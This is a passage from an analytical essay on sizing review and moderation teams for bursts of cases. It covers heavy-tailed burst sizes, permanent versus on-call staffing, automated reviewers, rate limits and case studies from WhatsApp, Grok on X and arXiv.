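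Power engineers have the same problem with blackouts. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (2025) concludes that a utility's records contain too few large events for a workable estimate of their mean cost. It recommends reporting how often costs exceed a chosen large amount and the slope of the tail beyond it. A review team could similarly record how many bursts a year exceed, say, ten hours of its capacity, and how quickly bursts beyond that point become rarer as they get larger.

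Teams then have to use the slope to estimate the risk of events larger than any they have seen. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) extends the slope beyond the largest blackout on record, up to an assumed maximum, because the record is unlikely to contain the worst possible blackout. That seems better than treating the largest past burst as the limit, but the estimate becomes less certain the further the slope is extended. Henderson and colleagues extrapolate from five years of claims to an event 100 times as large as the largest in the data, and expect one about every 206 years. If the largest event in the data happens once every five years, their range of slopes gives an interval of 125 to 245 years. That range doesn't include the uncertainty about whether the power law continues that far.

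### Reasons not to worry, and how good they are

Burst sizes can't follow a power law indefinitely, because a security company has a limited number of clients and a platform has a limited number of users. Such a limit makes the variance finite, but the variance may depend mostly on the limit. If bursts start at 100 cases and ν is 1.5, capping them at 10,000 cases gives a standard deviation of 540, and capping them at a million gives 1,970.

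Whether the limit matters depends on how often bursts would reach it. *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world* (2010) and Chakrabarty's *Effect of truncation on large deviations for heavy-tailed random vectors* (2011) distinguish hard truncation, where many observations would have exceeded the limit, from soft truncation, where hardly any would. Under soft truncation, the data behave much as if there were no limit. At ten bursts a year and ν = 1.5, about nine bursts in ten years would exceed a limit of 500 cases, but the chance that even one would exceed 100,000 is about 0.3%. A limit in the millions therefore makes little difference to a large platform. A security company with 25 clients is in a better position because it can work out what would happen if all 25 needed help at once.

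Another objection is that the results for very large backlogs assume an unlimited queue. Clegg, Landa and Rio (2013), in *Criticisms of modelling packet traffic using long-range dependence*, point out that a common class of heavy-tailed models predicts an infinite backlog, which doesn't happen in real traffic. They also rearranged recorded internet traffic to destroy its long-range correlations, and argue that such correlations contribute little to real queues. This is compatible with Chen and Hong's simulations, in which the order of arrivals accounted for most of the extra capacity, because their shuffling removed short-range correlations too.

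Studies disagree about how much long-range dependence matters in finite queues. *A critical look at power law modelling of the Internet* (2009) reports that some found it raises losses by several orders of magnitude, while others argued that correlations become irrelevant when buffers are small and time scales short. The second argument is convincing for a network router, which discards data when its small buffer fills up. It is weaker for a review team, because appeals and suspected break-ins usually stay in the queue until someone resolves them, so the backlog can build up for days.

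Some cases do expire, such as a post that nobody reads after a day. Expiry limits the backlog, but at the price of leaving cases unreviewed. Take the ten sources with a common trigger and a capacity of 1,000, and suppose every case expires after 24 hours. While the sources are active, 2,500 cases arrive an hour. If reviewers work in order of arrival, the backlog grows for 40 hours and then stays at 60,000, because from then on 1,500 cases expire every hour. The team never reaches 60% of the new arrivals, and the ones it does review have waited nearly a day. (Limits imposed on senders can also keep a queue finite, by making them wait instead.)

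The tail may also be lognormal, meaning the logarithm of burst size follows a normal distribution. *Internet Traffic Volumes Are Not Gaussian -- They Are Log-Normal* (2020) found this for traffic volumes in an 18-year study. A lognormal distribution has a finite variance, and its tail gets steeper as sizes increase. If the logarithms have a standard deviation of 1.5, a burst of at least 100 times the median size is 58 times rarer than one of at least 10 times the median, and a burst of at least 1,000 times the median is about 520 times rarer still. Zwart and colleagues note that their argument fails for such tails. How fast the backlog grows then affects more than a constant factor, so extra capacity helps more against the largest backlogs, even between the steps.

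The decoy data give this objection some support. Zhan and colleagues examined 2,880 series of hourly attack counts, each for one type of service at one address, and only about 2% had a tail heavy enough for infinite variance. But hourly counts measure how intense a burst is, not how long it lasts, and a moderate burst that goes on for weeks can create a large backlog.

Between 10 and 100 times the median, the lognormal tail in the example falls about as fast as a power law with ν = 1.8, so a few dozen recorded bursts are rarely enough to distinguish the two. They differ mainly in the probability of bursts larger than any on record. A planner can still calculate how long such a burst would take to clear without knowing how likely it is. For the team that normally receives 900 cases an hour and can decide 1,000, the four-hour burst took 140 hours to clear. A 12-hour burst of the same intensity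 would take 420 hours, or two and a half weeks.

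## How much capacity should be permanent and how much on call?

On-call reviewers take hours to start, and the event that makes one team call them can make many other teams call the same people. If they could start at once and cost nothing on quiet days, permanent staff would need to cover little more than the ordinary load, however large the bursts.

### What an idle hour costs

Suppose a permanent reviewer costs 1 unit an hour, busy or idle, and an on-call reviewer costs 2.5 units an hour but only while working. Adding a permanent reviewer costs 1 unit every hour and saves 2.5 units in each hour when the team would otherwise call someone in, so it saves money if such hours make up more than 1/2.5, or 40%, of the total. Permanent staff should therefore cover demand up to its 60th percentile, the level it exceeds 40% of the time. More generally, if an on-call hour costs r times as much as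 a permanent one, the team should need on-call staff in 1/r of hours. Inventory researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many will sell.

The table applies the rule to normally distributed demand with a mean of 100 reviewers, with enough on-call staff to cover the 99th percentile of demand.

| Cost of an on-call hour | Percentile that permanent staff cover | Permanent / on call, standard deviation 20 | Permanent / on call, standard deviation 50 |
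|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33rd | 91 / 55 | 78 / 138 |
| 2.5 | 60th | 105 / 41 | 113 / 104 |
| 4 | 75th | 113 / 33 | 134 / 83 |
| 10 | 90th | 126 / 21 | 164 / 52 |

If on-call reviewers cost 2.5 times as much as permanent ones, raising the standard deviation of demand from 20 to 50 adds only 8 permanent reviewers but 62 on-call ones. With a standard deviation of 20, the team pays about 119 units an hour on average, compared with 147 if it covered the 99th percentile with permanent staff alone. The exact split has little effect on the average cost, which is 120 with 100 permanent reviewers instead of 105.

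Because the rule uses only the 60th percentile, the size of rare bursts has almost no effect on permanent staffing. In a week with one four-hour burst, burst hours make up 2.4% of the total, so the 60th percentile of all hours is about the 61st percentile of ordinary ones. A much larger burst would require the same permanent staff but far more people on call. This helps when burst sizes are heavy-tailed and hard to estimate, but the planner still has to decide how many on-call reviewers to sign up.

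Most people also want to be paid for being available. If this standby fee is a quarter of a permanent wage, replacing an on-call reviewer with a permanent one saves the fee as well. The chance of needing on-call staff should then be (1 − 0.25)/2.5, or 30%. With a standard deviation of 20, the team needs 110 permanent reviewers and 36 on call, and the average cost rises to 129.

The fee also makes the last on-call reviewer expensive. At the 99th percentile, the team needs this person in 1% of hours, so it pays 25 units in fees for each hour worked, plus 2.5 for the work itself. Covering the 99th percentile makes sense only if the damage from leaving an hour of work undone is at least equal to the cost of 27.5 permanent hours.

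### What two-stage staffing can save

Emergency departments schedule most of their nurses weeks ahead and call in others, at higher pay, shortly before a shift. Hu, Chan and Dong developed a two-stage rule for this in *Prediction-Driven Surge Planning with Application to Emergency Department Nurse Staffing*. The manager first sets regular staffing so that the chance of needing extra nurses is 1/r, where r is the ratio of on-call pay to regular pay. Shortly before the shift, the manager forecasts the arrival rate and calls in enough nurses to cover the expected load plus a margin proportional to the square root of that load. In simulations of a New York emergency department, the method cut annual staffing costs by 10–16%, or $2–3 million.

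How much on-call staff save depends on what the forecast can predict. In the earlier example of an arrival rate that varies by 20%, a load of 100 has a standard deviation of about 22. A perfect forecast of the rate lowers that to the Poisson value of 10, so on-call staff can replace much of the permanent margin. If the rate varies by only 5%, the forecast lowers the standard deviation from 11 to 10, so on-call staff can replace little of the margin. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that, in large systems, on-call staff save the most when variation in the rate outweighs Poisson variation.

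Yang and Shen (2026), in *Two-Stage Staffing with Random Arrival Rate*, revisited the hospital case and used simulation to search for better schedules. These are the costs for one week:

| Schedule | Regular nurse shifts | Extra nurse shifts | Cost | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsvendor rule, regular staff only | 1,534 | 0 | $1,087,000 | 75 minutes |
| Two-stage rule of Hu and colleagues | 1,381 | 224 | $944,000 | 4 minutes |
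| Best found, regular staff only | 1,522 | 0 | $875,000 | 13 minutes |
| Best found, two-stage | 1,454 | 34 | $870,000 | 15 minutes |

The two-stage rule costs 13% less than the newsvendor rule, in line with the original finding. But the best schedule without on-call nurses costs less than either, and adding on-call nurses to it saves only another 0.6%. It uses almost the same number of shifts as the newsvendor schedule, so the savings come from when the nurses work. The simulation search put 120 regular nurses on Monday's day shift and 113 on the night shift. Fewer than half as many patients arrive at night, but many daytime patients are still there. A review team with a nightly backlog could similarly end up understaffed at night if it scheduled people according to arrivals alone.

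Extra staff hardly mattered in another of Yang and Shen's tests, where the best plan had 38 regular nurses and about one extra nurse on average. The setting was unusual because the department started the shift empty, an average treatment lasted a whole shift, and patients left waiting at the end added no further cost. Yang and Shen attribute the result to the small variation in the arrival rate, but their other tests suggest that the low cost of waiting mattered more. The next table uses their costs for a department that starts with 60 patients to show the saving from adding a second stage to the best single-stage plan.

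| Cost of waiting | Rate varies by 32% | Rate varies by 59% |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| 13 times as high | 9.5% | 18.6% |

A security team facing bursts probably falls near the bottom right of this table, and a team handling routine appeals probably falls near the top left. The empty start also matters less with ten-minute reviews, because the team settles into its usual pattern early in the shift.

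Call centres can buy extra help one call at a time, whereas extra nurses have to be paid for a whole shift. Koçağa, Armony and Ward (2014), in *Staffing Call Centers with Uncertain Arrival Rates and Co-sourcing*, studied a company that sets its own staffing in advance and pays an outside firm a fee for each call it passes on. Their policy uses square-root staffing in-house and sends new calls to the outside firm once the number of callers in the system reaches a threshold. Using both makes sense only if an outsourced call costs more than one answered in-house but less than losing the caller. Because the company decides after seeing the queue, outsourcing helps with chance variation as well as changes in the arrival rate.

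The main results of both nurse studies assume that the manager knows the arrival rate before the shift. Hu, Chan and colleagues tested the method for four months in a large emergency department, where managers called in extra nurses one day ahead (*Implementing a prediction driven framework for emergency department nurse staffing*, 2025). The average forecast error was 13.4% weeks ahead and 12.1% a day ahead. Measured by squared error, the day-ahead forecast removed only about 22% of the uncertainty left by the earlier one.

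The trial cut staffing costs by $162 an hour, while the average wait rose from 29 to 33 minutes. Managers reported that they could not find enough nurses for 41% of day shifts, and on average the department had 3.5 fewer nurses at work than the method recommended. The number of extra nurses on duty fell by 2.5 from its level before the trial. At $65 an hour each, that drop alone would account for the saving, so some of the saving may come from shifts that managers wanted to fill and couldn't.

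### Help that arrives after the burst

In the earlier example, a team that can decide 1,000 cases an hour has a backlog of 14,000 after a four-hour burst. Suppose on-call reviewers add 500 decisions an hour and stay until the backlog is gone.

| On-call reviewers start | Peak backlog | Recovery time after the burst |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 12,000 | 20 hours |
| 6 hours after the burst begins | 14,000 | 25 hours |
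| 24 hours after it begins | 14,000 | 40 hours |
| 72 hours after it begins | 14,000 | 80 hours |
| Never | 14,000 | 140 hours |

With a six-hour delay, help arrives two hours after the burst ends, when the backlog is down to 13,800 cases. The extra reviewers raise the surplus from 100 cases an hour to 600, which clears the rest in 23 hours. The delay therefore slows recovery only a little, but the help comes too late to reduce the peak backlog. If reviewers take cases in order of arrival, the last case in the burst still waits 10 hours, compared with 14 without help and 8 with immediate help.

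At ten minutes a case, the 500 extra decisions an hour require about 83 on-call reviewers. Paying them 2.5 units an hour for 23 hours costs about 4,800 units. Without them, the team would need another 66 permanent reviewers on duty day and night to recover in 25 hours, and they would cost about the same amount every three days. On-call staff are therefore cheaper unless bursts come more often than about every three days, although the permanent reviewers would also lower the peak to 12,400.

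This comparison counts only recovery time. Some cases can't wait six hours, such as an alert about an intruder who may move to another computer within half an hour. Permanent capacity has to cover those cases, even if on-call capacity would cost less. If 10% of the cases in the burst are urgent, they arrive at 450 an hour, and a team that can handle 1,000 an hour can keep up if it recognises them and takes them first. If 30% are urgent, they arrive at 1,350 an hour, and the team needs more permanent reviewers.

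The table also assumes that the on-call reviewers know the rules and have access to the systems. If training takes two weeks, a person hired on the day of the burst can't help, because even the unaided team will have finished after six days. Former reviewers and employees in related jobs are more useful if they keep up their training. A team can test their readiness by calling them in on a quiet day and counting how many are deciding cases after two hours.

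### Can a forecast make up for the delay?

Gurjar and Camp trained a model on the university's alerts to predict whether the smoothed alert rate would exceed its 95th percentile at any time in the next 30 minutes. For critical alerts, 94% of its warnings were correct, and it gave a warning in 93% of the minutes when it should have. But a warning also counts as correct if the surge has already begun, so these figures don't show how often the model gives advance notice.

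Even a full half-hour's notice wouldn't help much with calling people in. In the example, the on-call reviewers would arrive after five and a half hours instead of six, and the recovery would be 25 minutes shorter. The rate is also above the 95th percentile for an average of 72 minutes a day, which is too often to justify a call-out. The warning would be more useful for reassigning people already at work, such as analysts writing reports or tuning detection rules.

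Longer forecasts can help if people need only a couple of hours' notice. Yang, Feelders and Siebes (2026), in *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions*, simulated an intensive care unit where extra nurses arrive two hours after the request and stay for eight. Requesting nurses according to current demand left the unit short by 14 nurse-hours a day on average but overstaffed by 121. Using forecasts of patients' deterioration instead cut the overstaffing to 46 but raised the shortage to 17. In one simulated surge, forecasting also reduced the shortage, from 35 nurse-hours to 24.

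When the model underestimated every patient's risk by 30%, the average shortage rose from 17 nurse-hours to 30. When it overestimated the risks by 30%, the shortage fell slightly, but staffing costs rose by 24%. A review team that calls people in based on a forecast should probably also err toward calling in too many. This wastes less staff time than it would in intensive care, because a reviewer who arrives after the peak can work on the backlog, while a nurse who arrives too late may have no patient to treat.

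The most useful forecasts may come from planned events, such as product releases. A company can schedule extra reviewers at ordinary pay before a release and send them home if nothing happens.

### Conventional, contingency and crisis care

US hospital planners distinguish three levels of care in a surge. In conventional care, a hospital uses its usual rooms, staff and supplies. In contingency care, it makes substitutions that should have little effect on patients, such as treating them in a recovery room or asking nurses from another department to help. In crisis care, the hospital can no longer meet its usual standard and tries to do the most good with what it has. The levels separate measures that are mainly expensive or inconvenient from those that make care worse, and planners try to use up the first kind before resorting to the second.

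A review team could define its own levels before a burst:

| Level | Who reviews | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | The scheduled team | Nothing |
| Contingency | On-call reviewers and trained staff from other teams | Managers postpone training, audits and low-risk cases, but reviewers apply the same standard to each decision |
| Crisis | Everyone available, plus software with more freedom to act | Reviewers check less evidence, and some decisions may be wrong |

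Each level needs a trigger that a duty manager can check quickly, such as the wait for a new case (the backlog divided by hourly capacity). If the target is four hours, the team with a capacity of 1,000 cases an hour should move to contingency measures by the time the backlog reaches 4,000, 69 minutes into the burst. Since on-call staff need time to arrive, the manager should act earlier, for example when the backlog reaches 1,000 after 17 minutes and is still growing.

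The team also needs to decide in advance who can authorise the crisis level and when it ends. Reviewers should mark the decisions they make under it so they can reopen the doubtful ones later. Reopening them adds work after the burst, which the planner should include in the recovery time.

Hospitals can also move patients to where there is room. Parker, Ganjkhanloo and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Hospital Capacity Management During Demand Surges*, applied an optimisation model to past data from a hospital system at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic. Allocating beds better and transferring just 32 patients over 63 days could have reduced the need for surge capacity by nearly 90%. A company with several review sites might similarly reduce its need for on-call staff by sharing cases between sites first. This depends on some sites having spare capacity, so it works better when a burst affects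 one language or region than when a common trigger affects them all.

### When every client calls the same contractor

A contractor that serves many clients can offer surge capacity cheaply, because the same reviewers can cover bursts that hit different clients at different times. *An Outsourcing Model for Alert Analysis in a Cybersecurity Operations Center* (Shah, Ganesan and colleagues, 2020) presents a design for such a system for security alerts. Every hour, a program collects the previous hour's alerts from all clients and chooses analysts by price, speed and error rate. Analysts give a 10% discount if hired for more than four hours and 15% for eight or more, but nobody works more than 12 hours. Covering the 23-hour recovery in the example with 83 reviewers at a time would therefore take about 167 people.

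Their model assumes that a large pool of vetted analysts is always available, and Koçağa and colleagues assume that the outside firm has ample capacity. Suppose a contractor has 20 clients, and each needs 50 extra reviewers on 5% of days. If the bursts are independent, 200 reviewers, enough for four clients at once, can meet all requests on 99.7% of days. If a common trigger makes all 20 clients call on the same day, they need 1,000 reviewers, and an even split of the 200 gives each client 10 of the 50 it expected.

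A contractor's past record may not reveal the problem. Suppose common triggers, such as a major software flaw or an attack in the news, cause bursts at all 20 clients on 1% of days, and each client has a burst of its own on another 4%. The contractor can truthfully report that it meets every request on about 99% of days. But each client needs help on only 5% of days, so about one in five of its requests comes when all the others need help too, and goes mostly unmet.

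A client can ask a contractor how many reviewers it employs, how many it has promised across all clients, and how many of its other clients use the same software or operate in the same country. The client can also pay for reviewers whom the contractor may not assign to anyone else. That guarantee should cost nearly as much as permanent staff, because the contractor can't earn money from those reviewers while they are on standby. Using two contractors helps only if they don't recruit from the same people. Little public data seems to exist on how often shared contractors fall short in a burst, so the size of the risk is hard to judge.

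### Automated reviewers as surge capacity

Automated reviewers have almost no standby cost and very little activation delay, because a company can rent more computing power within minutes and stop paying for it after the burst. If software could decide nearly every case as well as a person, a burst would mainly increase the computing bill, and the split between permanent and on-call staff would matter much less.

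The evidence that software can reduce the workload is fairly strong, at least for security alerts. In the studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed, DeepCASE, a system that groups similar sequences of alerts so that analysts can judge them together, reduced analysts' workload by about 90% on real company data. A 2025 system by Jalalvand and colleagues, which learns from analysts' feedback when to ask for help, passed 37% fewer alerts to people, though only in simulations. But when Singh and colleagues (2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months, they found that the analysts mostly wanted help understanding commands and writing text, not deciding serious cases.

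Ndichu and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in critical security work. Only a few of the 87 core studies in their survey tested a system in real operations, and models can lose accuracy as the mix of alerts changes. Many of the systems are much older than today's leading models, so the survey may understate what software can now do. But a surge planner mainly needs to know how software performs in the first hours of a new kind of burst, which average accuracy in ordinary weeks doesn't show, even for a much better model.

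New material can raise both the number of cases and the share that software can't decide. Suppose 10,000 cases arrive an hour and software refers 5% of them, or 500, to human reviewers. If a burst of new material multiplies arrivals by five and raises the share referred to 20%, reviewers receive 10,000 cases an hour, 20 times as many as before. Their workload would stay the same only if the share fell to 1%. After the Christchurch attack, about a fifth of the copies of the video that Facebook blocked or removed in the first day had got past its upload filter. Facebook could add each new variant to the filter once it had identified it, so the share referred to reviewers need not stay high for the whole burst.

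Using the software to examine every raw event can be too expensive. At a hypothetical price of two cents a case, reviewing the 582 million requests that Cloudflare matched to the React flaw would cost about $11.6 million. Simple filters and grouping therefore have to come first, so that the more expensive model reviews only what remains. A team that rents its model from an AI company also shares that supplier with other customers, who may need more capacity at the same time.

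Automated reviewers also tend to repeat their mistakes. If software gets 2% of cases wrong, it will make about 1,000 errors in 50,000 unrelated cases, give or take 60. If the cases are near-copies of each other, the software may get all of them right or all of them wrong. The average is still 1,000 errors, but only because there is a 2% chance of 50,000 errors, and that chance is probably higher for material the software has never seen. A second model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Human reviewers who follow the same bad instruction can fail together too, though some of them are likely to question it.

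People can check for this by reviewing a random sample of decisions. Reviewing 300 takes 50 hours at ten minutes each, however large the burst, and if all 300 are correct, the error rate is probably below 1%. Other human work grows with the burst. Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 imply about 3.5 appeals for every 100 banned accounts. At that rate, if software banned 50,000 accounts in a burst, people would have to handle about 1,750 appeals. A security team may also want a person to approve drastic steps, such as disconnecting a hospital's server.

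Better automation leaves far fewer cases for people to review during a surge. If software passed on 0.1% of 10,000 cases an hour, the ordinary work would occupy fewer than two reviewers, and a twentyfold increase would require 33. If it passed on 5%, the same increase would require 1,667. Finding 33 people is far easier, but a company that normally needs two reviewers may not have another 31 employees who know how to do the work. It would have to train employees who normally do other jobs and give them real cases often enough to stay competent, including some that the software could have handled.

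## Can rate limits keep a burst away from reviewers?

Rate limits can guarantee a maximum review backlog if the team can keep up with the steady traffic the limits allow. They work best when a few accounts each send a lot. When a common trigger makes many accounts each send a little, the maximum backlog may be too high for the guarantee to help much.

### How a token bucket works

Many services limit each account with a token bucket. The bucket holds up to σ tokens, and the service adds ρ tokens an hour until it is full. Each request uses one token, and the service refuses or delays requests from an account whose bucket is empty. An account with a full bucket can therefore send σ requests at once, but in any period of t hours it can send at most σ + ρt. If σ is 20 and ρ is 1, the account can send up to 20 requests in the first minute and up to 44 in the first day.

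In 1991 the engineer Rene Cruz used this kind of limit to calculate how long data could wait in a computer network, and the approach grew into a field called network calculus. *On Traffic Characterization in Time-Sensitive Networking and Deterministic Networking* (Jiang, 2026) reviews the main results. Limits on separate accounts add up, so together the accounts can send at most Σσ + tΣρ requests in t hours, where Σ is the sum over all accounts.

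Suppose for now that every request needs review and that the team decides c cases an hour whenever any are waiting. Go back to the last moment when the queue was empty, t hours ago. Since then, at most Σσ + tΣρ cases have arrived, and the team has decided ct of them. The backlog is therefore at most

Σσ − (c − Σρ)t

If c is at least Σρ, the second term can only reduce the backlog, so the backlog never exceeds Σσ. If reviewers take cases in order of arrival, no case waits longer than Σσ/c hours.

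This argument uses no probabilities. *Sub-additive service curves in the Network Calculus analysis* (2026) explains that a planner needs to know only the limits on traffic and the rate of service, not when requests will arrive. The bound holds even if every account sends its full allowance in the same second, and it rules out the unlimited backlogs that heavy-tailed bursts can otherwise cause.

### A service with 50,000 accounts

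Suppose a service has 50,000 accounts, each with an allowance of 20 requests that refills by one an hour. Software sends 1% of requests to human reviewers, who can decide 1,000 cases an hour. If every account keeps sending at its refill rate, reviewers receive 500 cases an hour and can keep up. But if all the accounts use their full allowances at once, they send a million requests and create 10,000 cases, the last of which waits ten hours.

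The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Cases per hour from refills | Largest backlog | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 10,000 | 10 hours |
| Allowance of 5 instead of 20 | 500 | 2,500 | 2.5 hours |
| Capacity of 2,000 an hour | 500 | 10,000 | 5 hours |
| 2% of requests go to review | 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 hours |
| 10% of requests go to review | 5,000 | no limit | no limit |

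The guarantee fails once more than 2% of requests go to review. At 10%, a synchronised burst creates 100,000 cases at once. Refills then add 5,000 cases an hour, but the team can decide only 1,000. After a day the backlog is 196,000 and still growing, although no account has broken its limit. The rate limit applies to requests, and the share of them that needs review can rise without warning, especially in a burst of new material.

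Delays before review can also bunch cases together. According to Jiang, if a system holds traffic for up to Δ hours, the burst it releases can be larger by ρΔ for each account. If the screening software in the example stalls for five hours and then releases everything, the largest possible backlog rises from 10,000 cases to 12,500.

New accounts also weaken the guarantee, because each one starts with a full bucket of 20 tokens. The team's hourly surplus of 500 cases corresponds to 50,000 requests, which 2,500 new accounts can send as soon as they open. If people keep opening more than 2,500 accounts an hour, the backlog grows without limit. Giving each new account one token instead of 20 raises that threshold to 50,000 accounts an hour, although the refills of all those accounts soon add up too.

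For most bursts, the bound is far higher than the number of cases that reviewers will receive. If a news event prompts 5% of the accounts to use their full allowances and the rest create no cases, reviewers receive only 500 cases, or half an hour's work. A planner can repeat this calculation for several levels of participation and reserve the worst case for setting the allowance.

### Per-account limits and global caps

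The guarantee becomes impractical on a very large service. With 50 million accounts and the same limits, refills alone could bring 500,000 cases an hour. To protect a team that can decide 1,000 cases an hour, the service would have to limit each account to one request every three weeks, even though most accounts send nothing on most days. A strict guarantee is realistic for a company with a modest number of business customers, or for an action that people rarely need.

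A global cap limits all accounts together, so it works no matter how many there are. If the service accepts at most 100,000 requests an hour and 1% go to review, reviewers never get more than the 1,000 cases an hour they can handle, apart from any initial burst the cap allows. The service can also cap flagged requests, refusing them automatically when the review queue is full. This still works if the flagged share rises to 10%.

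A global cap can block ordinary users along with abusive ones. Suppose ordinary users send 50,000 requests an hour, and 500 automated accounts send 1,000 each. Only 100,000 of the 550,000 requests fit under the cap. If the service picks them at random, it refuses 82% of ordinary requests because of 1% of its accounts. With the per-account limits, the automated accounts could send 10,000 requests at first and 500 an hour afterwards, which would leave enough room for everyone else. It therefore makes sense to apply per-account limits first and keep a global cap for emergencies.

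Targeting can also work when a surge has a recognisable source. In June 2026, heavy traffic slowed the interface that programs use to fetch data from arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review. arXiv's staff reported in a notice to users, *Rate limit issue* (Maltzan, 2026), that the interface had also been refusing requests too quickly, and that they had added limits on the new traffic contributing to the problem.

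A third possibility is to limit how many undecided cases an account can have. If each of the 50,000 accounts can have only one, the backlog can't exceed 50,000, whatever share of requests the software flags. That is still 50 hours of work, so the limit is mainly a backstop. While a case is open, the service can refuse the account's further flagged requests or add them to the same case.

### WhatsApp's limits on forwarding

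When cases spread by contagion, a service can limit how far each item travels instead of how much each account sends. WhatsApp has done this several times. Early versions let users send a message to as many as 256 chats at once, and WhatsApp later cut the limit on forwarding to 20 and then to five. In April 2020, it began limiting users to one chat at a time when they forwarded a message that had already been forwarded many times (five or more, according to NDTV).

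WhatsApp (2020) reported that its earlier limits cut total forwards worldwide by 25%. Two weeks after it limited the forwarding of highly forwarded messages to one chat at a time, it reported a 70% fall in such messages, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in 'viral message' forwards after applying limits* (2020). Much of that fall may simply reflect the lower limit. If everyone had been forwarding these messages to five chats and now forwarded them to one, the number would have dropped by 80%. Neither figure has a comparison group or shows how many fewer people saw a false or harmful message.

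Even a moderate reduction in copying could greatly reduce the number of reviewers needed. In the self-exciting model with a branching ratio of 0.8, the average cluster has five cases and a load of 100 requires 200 reviewers. If a rate limit cuts the follow-ups from each case by a quarter, the branching ratio falls to 0.6 and the average cluster to 2.5 cases. The load halves, and because arrivals are also less clustered, the team needs only about 86 reviewers. This estimate assumes that all the clustering comes from copying and none from a common trigger.

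Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) tested forwarding limits in a simulation in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* They joined public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia and tracked 784,000 distinct images around elections. They then built a network from the groups' shared members and simulated a message spreading through it like an infection. Users who saw the message had some chance of forwarding it, up to a limit of five, 20 or 256 groups.

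The limits slowed the spread about tenfold at every level of contagiousness, and by up to a hundredfold compared with the original limit of 256. They didn't stop a highly contagious message from reaching the whole network, partly because a single forward can reach a group of 256 people. In a version that used the timing of real posts and a limit of five groups, a message reached 60% of users in the Indian network within 200 minutes, but took about two days to reach half in Brazil.

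Delaying cases can help reviewers even if the total number stays the same. The four-hour burst described earlier added 14,400 cases to the usual 900 an hour. The next table shows the effect of a rate limit that spreads those extra cases over 40 hours.

| Capacity per hour | Peak backlog, 4-hour burst | Peak backlog, 40-hour burst |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14,000 | 10,400 |
| 1,200 | 13,200 | 2,400 |
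| 1,300 | 12,800 | 0 |

Slowing the burst tenfold lowers the peak backlog by only a quarter for a team with 11% headroom, but eliminates the backlog for a team with 44%. Spread limits are therefore a poor substitute for headroom, though they make a moderate amount of it much more effective. Slowing the burst also gives on-call reviewers time to arrive before the peak. Melo and colleagues suggest using the extra time to identify a message early and disable forwarding for that message alone.

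### The restrictions on Grok

A company can also turn off the feature that people are misusing. Suppose it does this one hour into the four-hour burst and arrivals fall back to normal at once. A team with a capacity of 1,000 then has a backlog of 3,500 instead of 14,000 and clears it in 35 hours instead of 140. Quick action matters more here than a perfectly targeted rule, because every further hour of the burst adds 35 hours to the recovery.

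Per-account limits may do little to stop a burst of misuse on a large network. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that image generation on X was at first free, with daily limits, but users still produced a wave of sexualised Grok images. If the limit had been ten images a day, for example, 60,000 users could have produced the nearly 600,000 images posted on the busiest day. AI companies commonly set usage limits to share out computing power, but there seems to be little public evidence of how those limits affect misuse.

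By January 9, 2026, users on X were getting replies from Grok that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. This greatly reduced the number of accounts that could make images and meant that new accounts had to pay. eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery* notes that it also tied image requests to verified payment details, so X could more easily identify abusers. Nolan (2026) reported that critics called the move insulting and ineffective because paying users could still make the images.

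In a second step on January 14, X announced measures to stop Grok from undressing real people in images, as Kapoor reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026). The measures also covered paying subscribers, but TechSpot (2026) mentions reports that users could easily get around them.

The timing suggests that the first step had a substantial effect. The steep fall in revealing images that AI Forensics measured had happened by January 13–14, when the second step had barely begun. Users may also have lost interest, or X may have made changes it didn't announce. Some of the activity probably moved to the separate Grok app, which still let people generate images without subscribing. Images made there didn't appear publicly, so counts of posts on X would miss them. None of these reports gives the number of complaints that reached X's moderators.

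### arXiv's cap of two papers a month

On October 1, 2026, arXiv began limiting each person to two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Submissions had reached 40,363 in September, almost twice the number two years earlier, and produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. AI tools are a major cause of the growth because they make papers quicker to write.

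In October, submissions rose again, to a then-record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That 4.4% increase exceeded the average monthly growth of about 2.8% over the previous two years. So the cap didn't stop the growth, and it had no obvious effect on the growth rate. One month of data isn't enough to say more, because submissions vary with the academic calendar and might have risen faster without the cap.

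A per-person limit reduces the total only if many people would otherwise exceed it. At two papers each, about 21,100 people could have submitted everything that arXiv received in October. The limit also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so ten co-authors who take turns can submit 20 papers a month. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the limit this way.

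The total number of submissions may not be the right measure of success, however. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. Good papers could wait days or weeks as a result. Suppose 2,000 of 40,000 submissions are excess papers from such authors and take an hour each to moderate, while the others take three minutes. Removing them would cut moderators' work by about half, from 3,900 hours to 1,900, but it would cut submissions by only 5%, which two months of ordinary growth would hide. Comparing moderation hours and waiting times before and after the cap would be a much better test.

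It is also unclear how far the result applies to misuse. Most of these submissions broke no law, and arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it and the research meets its standards. Researchers submit under their own names and have reputations to lose. Since January 2026, new authors have also needed an endorsement from an established author, whereas an academic email address used to be enough. Spammers who can open accounts freely would probably evade a similar cap much more often. arXiv also faces a lasting rise in submissions, so its experience is weak evidence of how a limit would perform in a burst of a few hours.

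### What limits cost ordinary users

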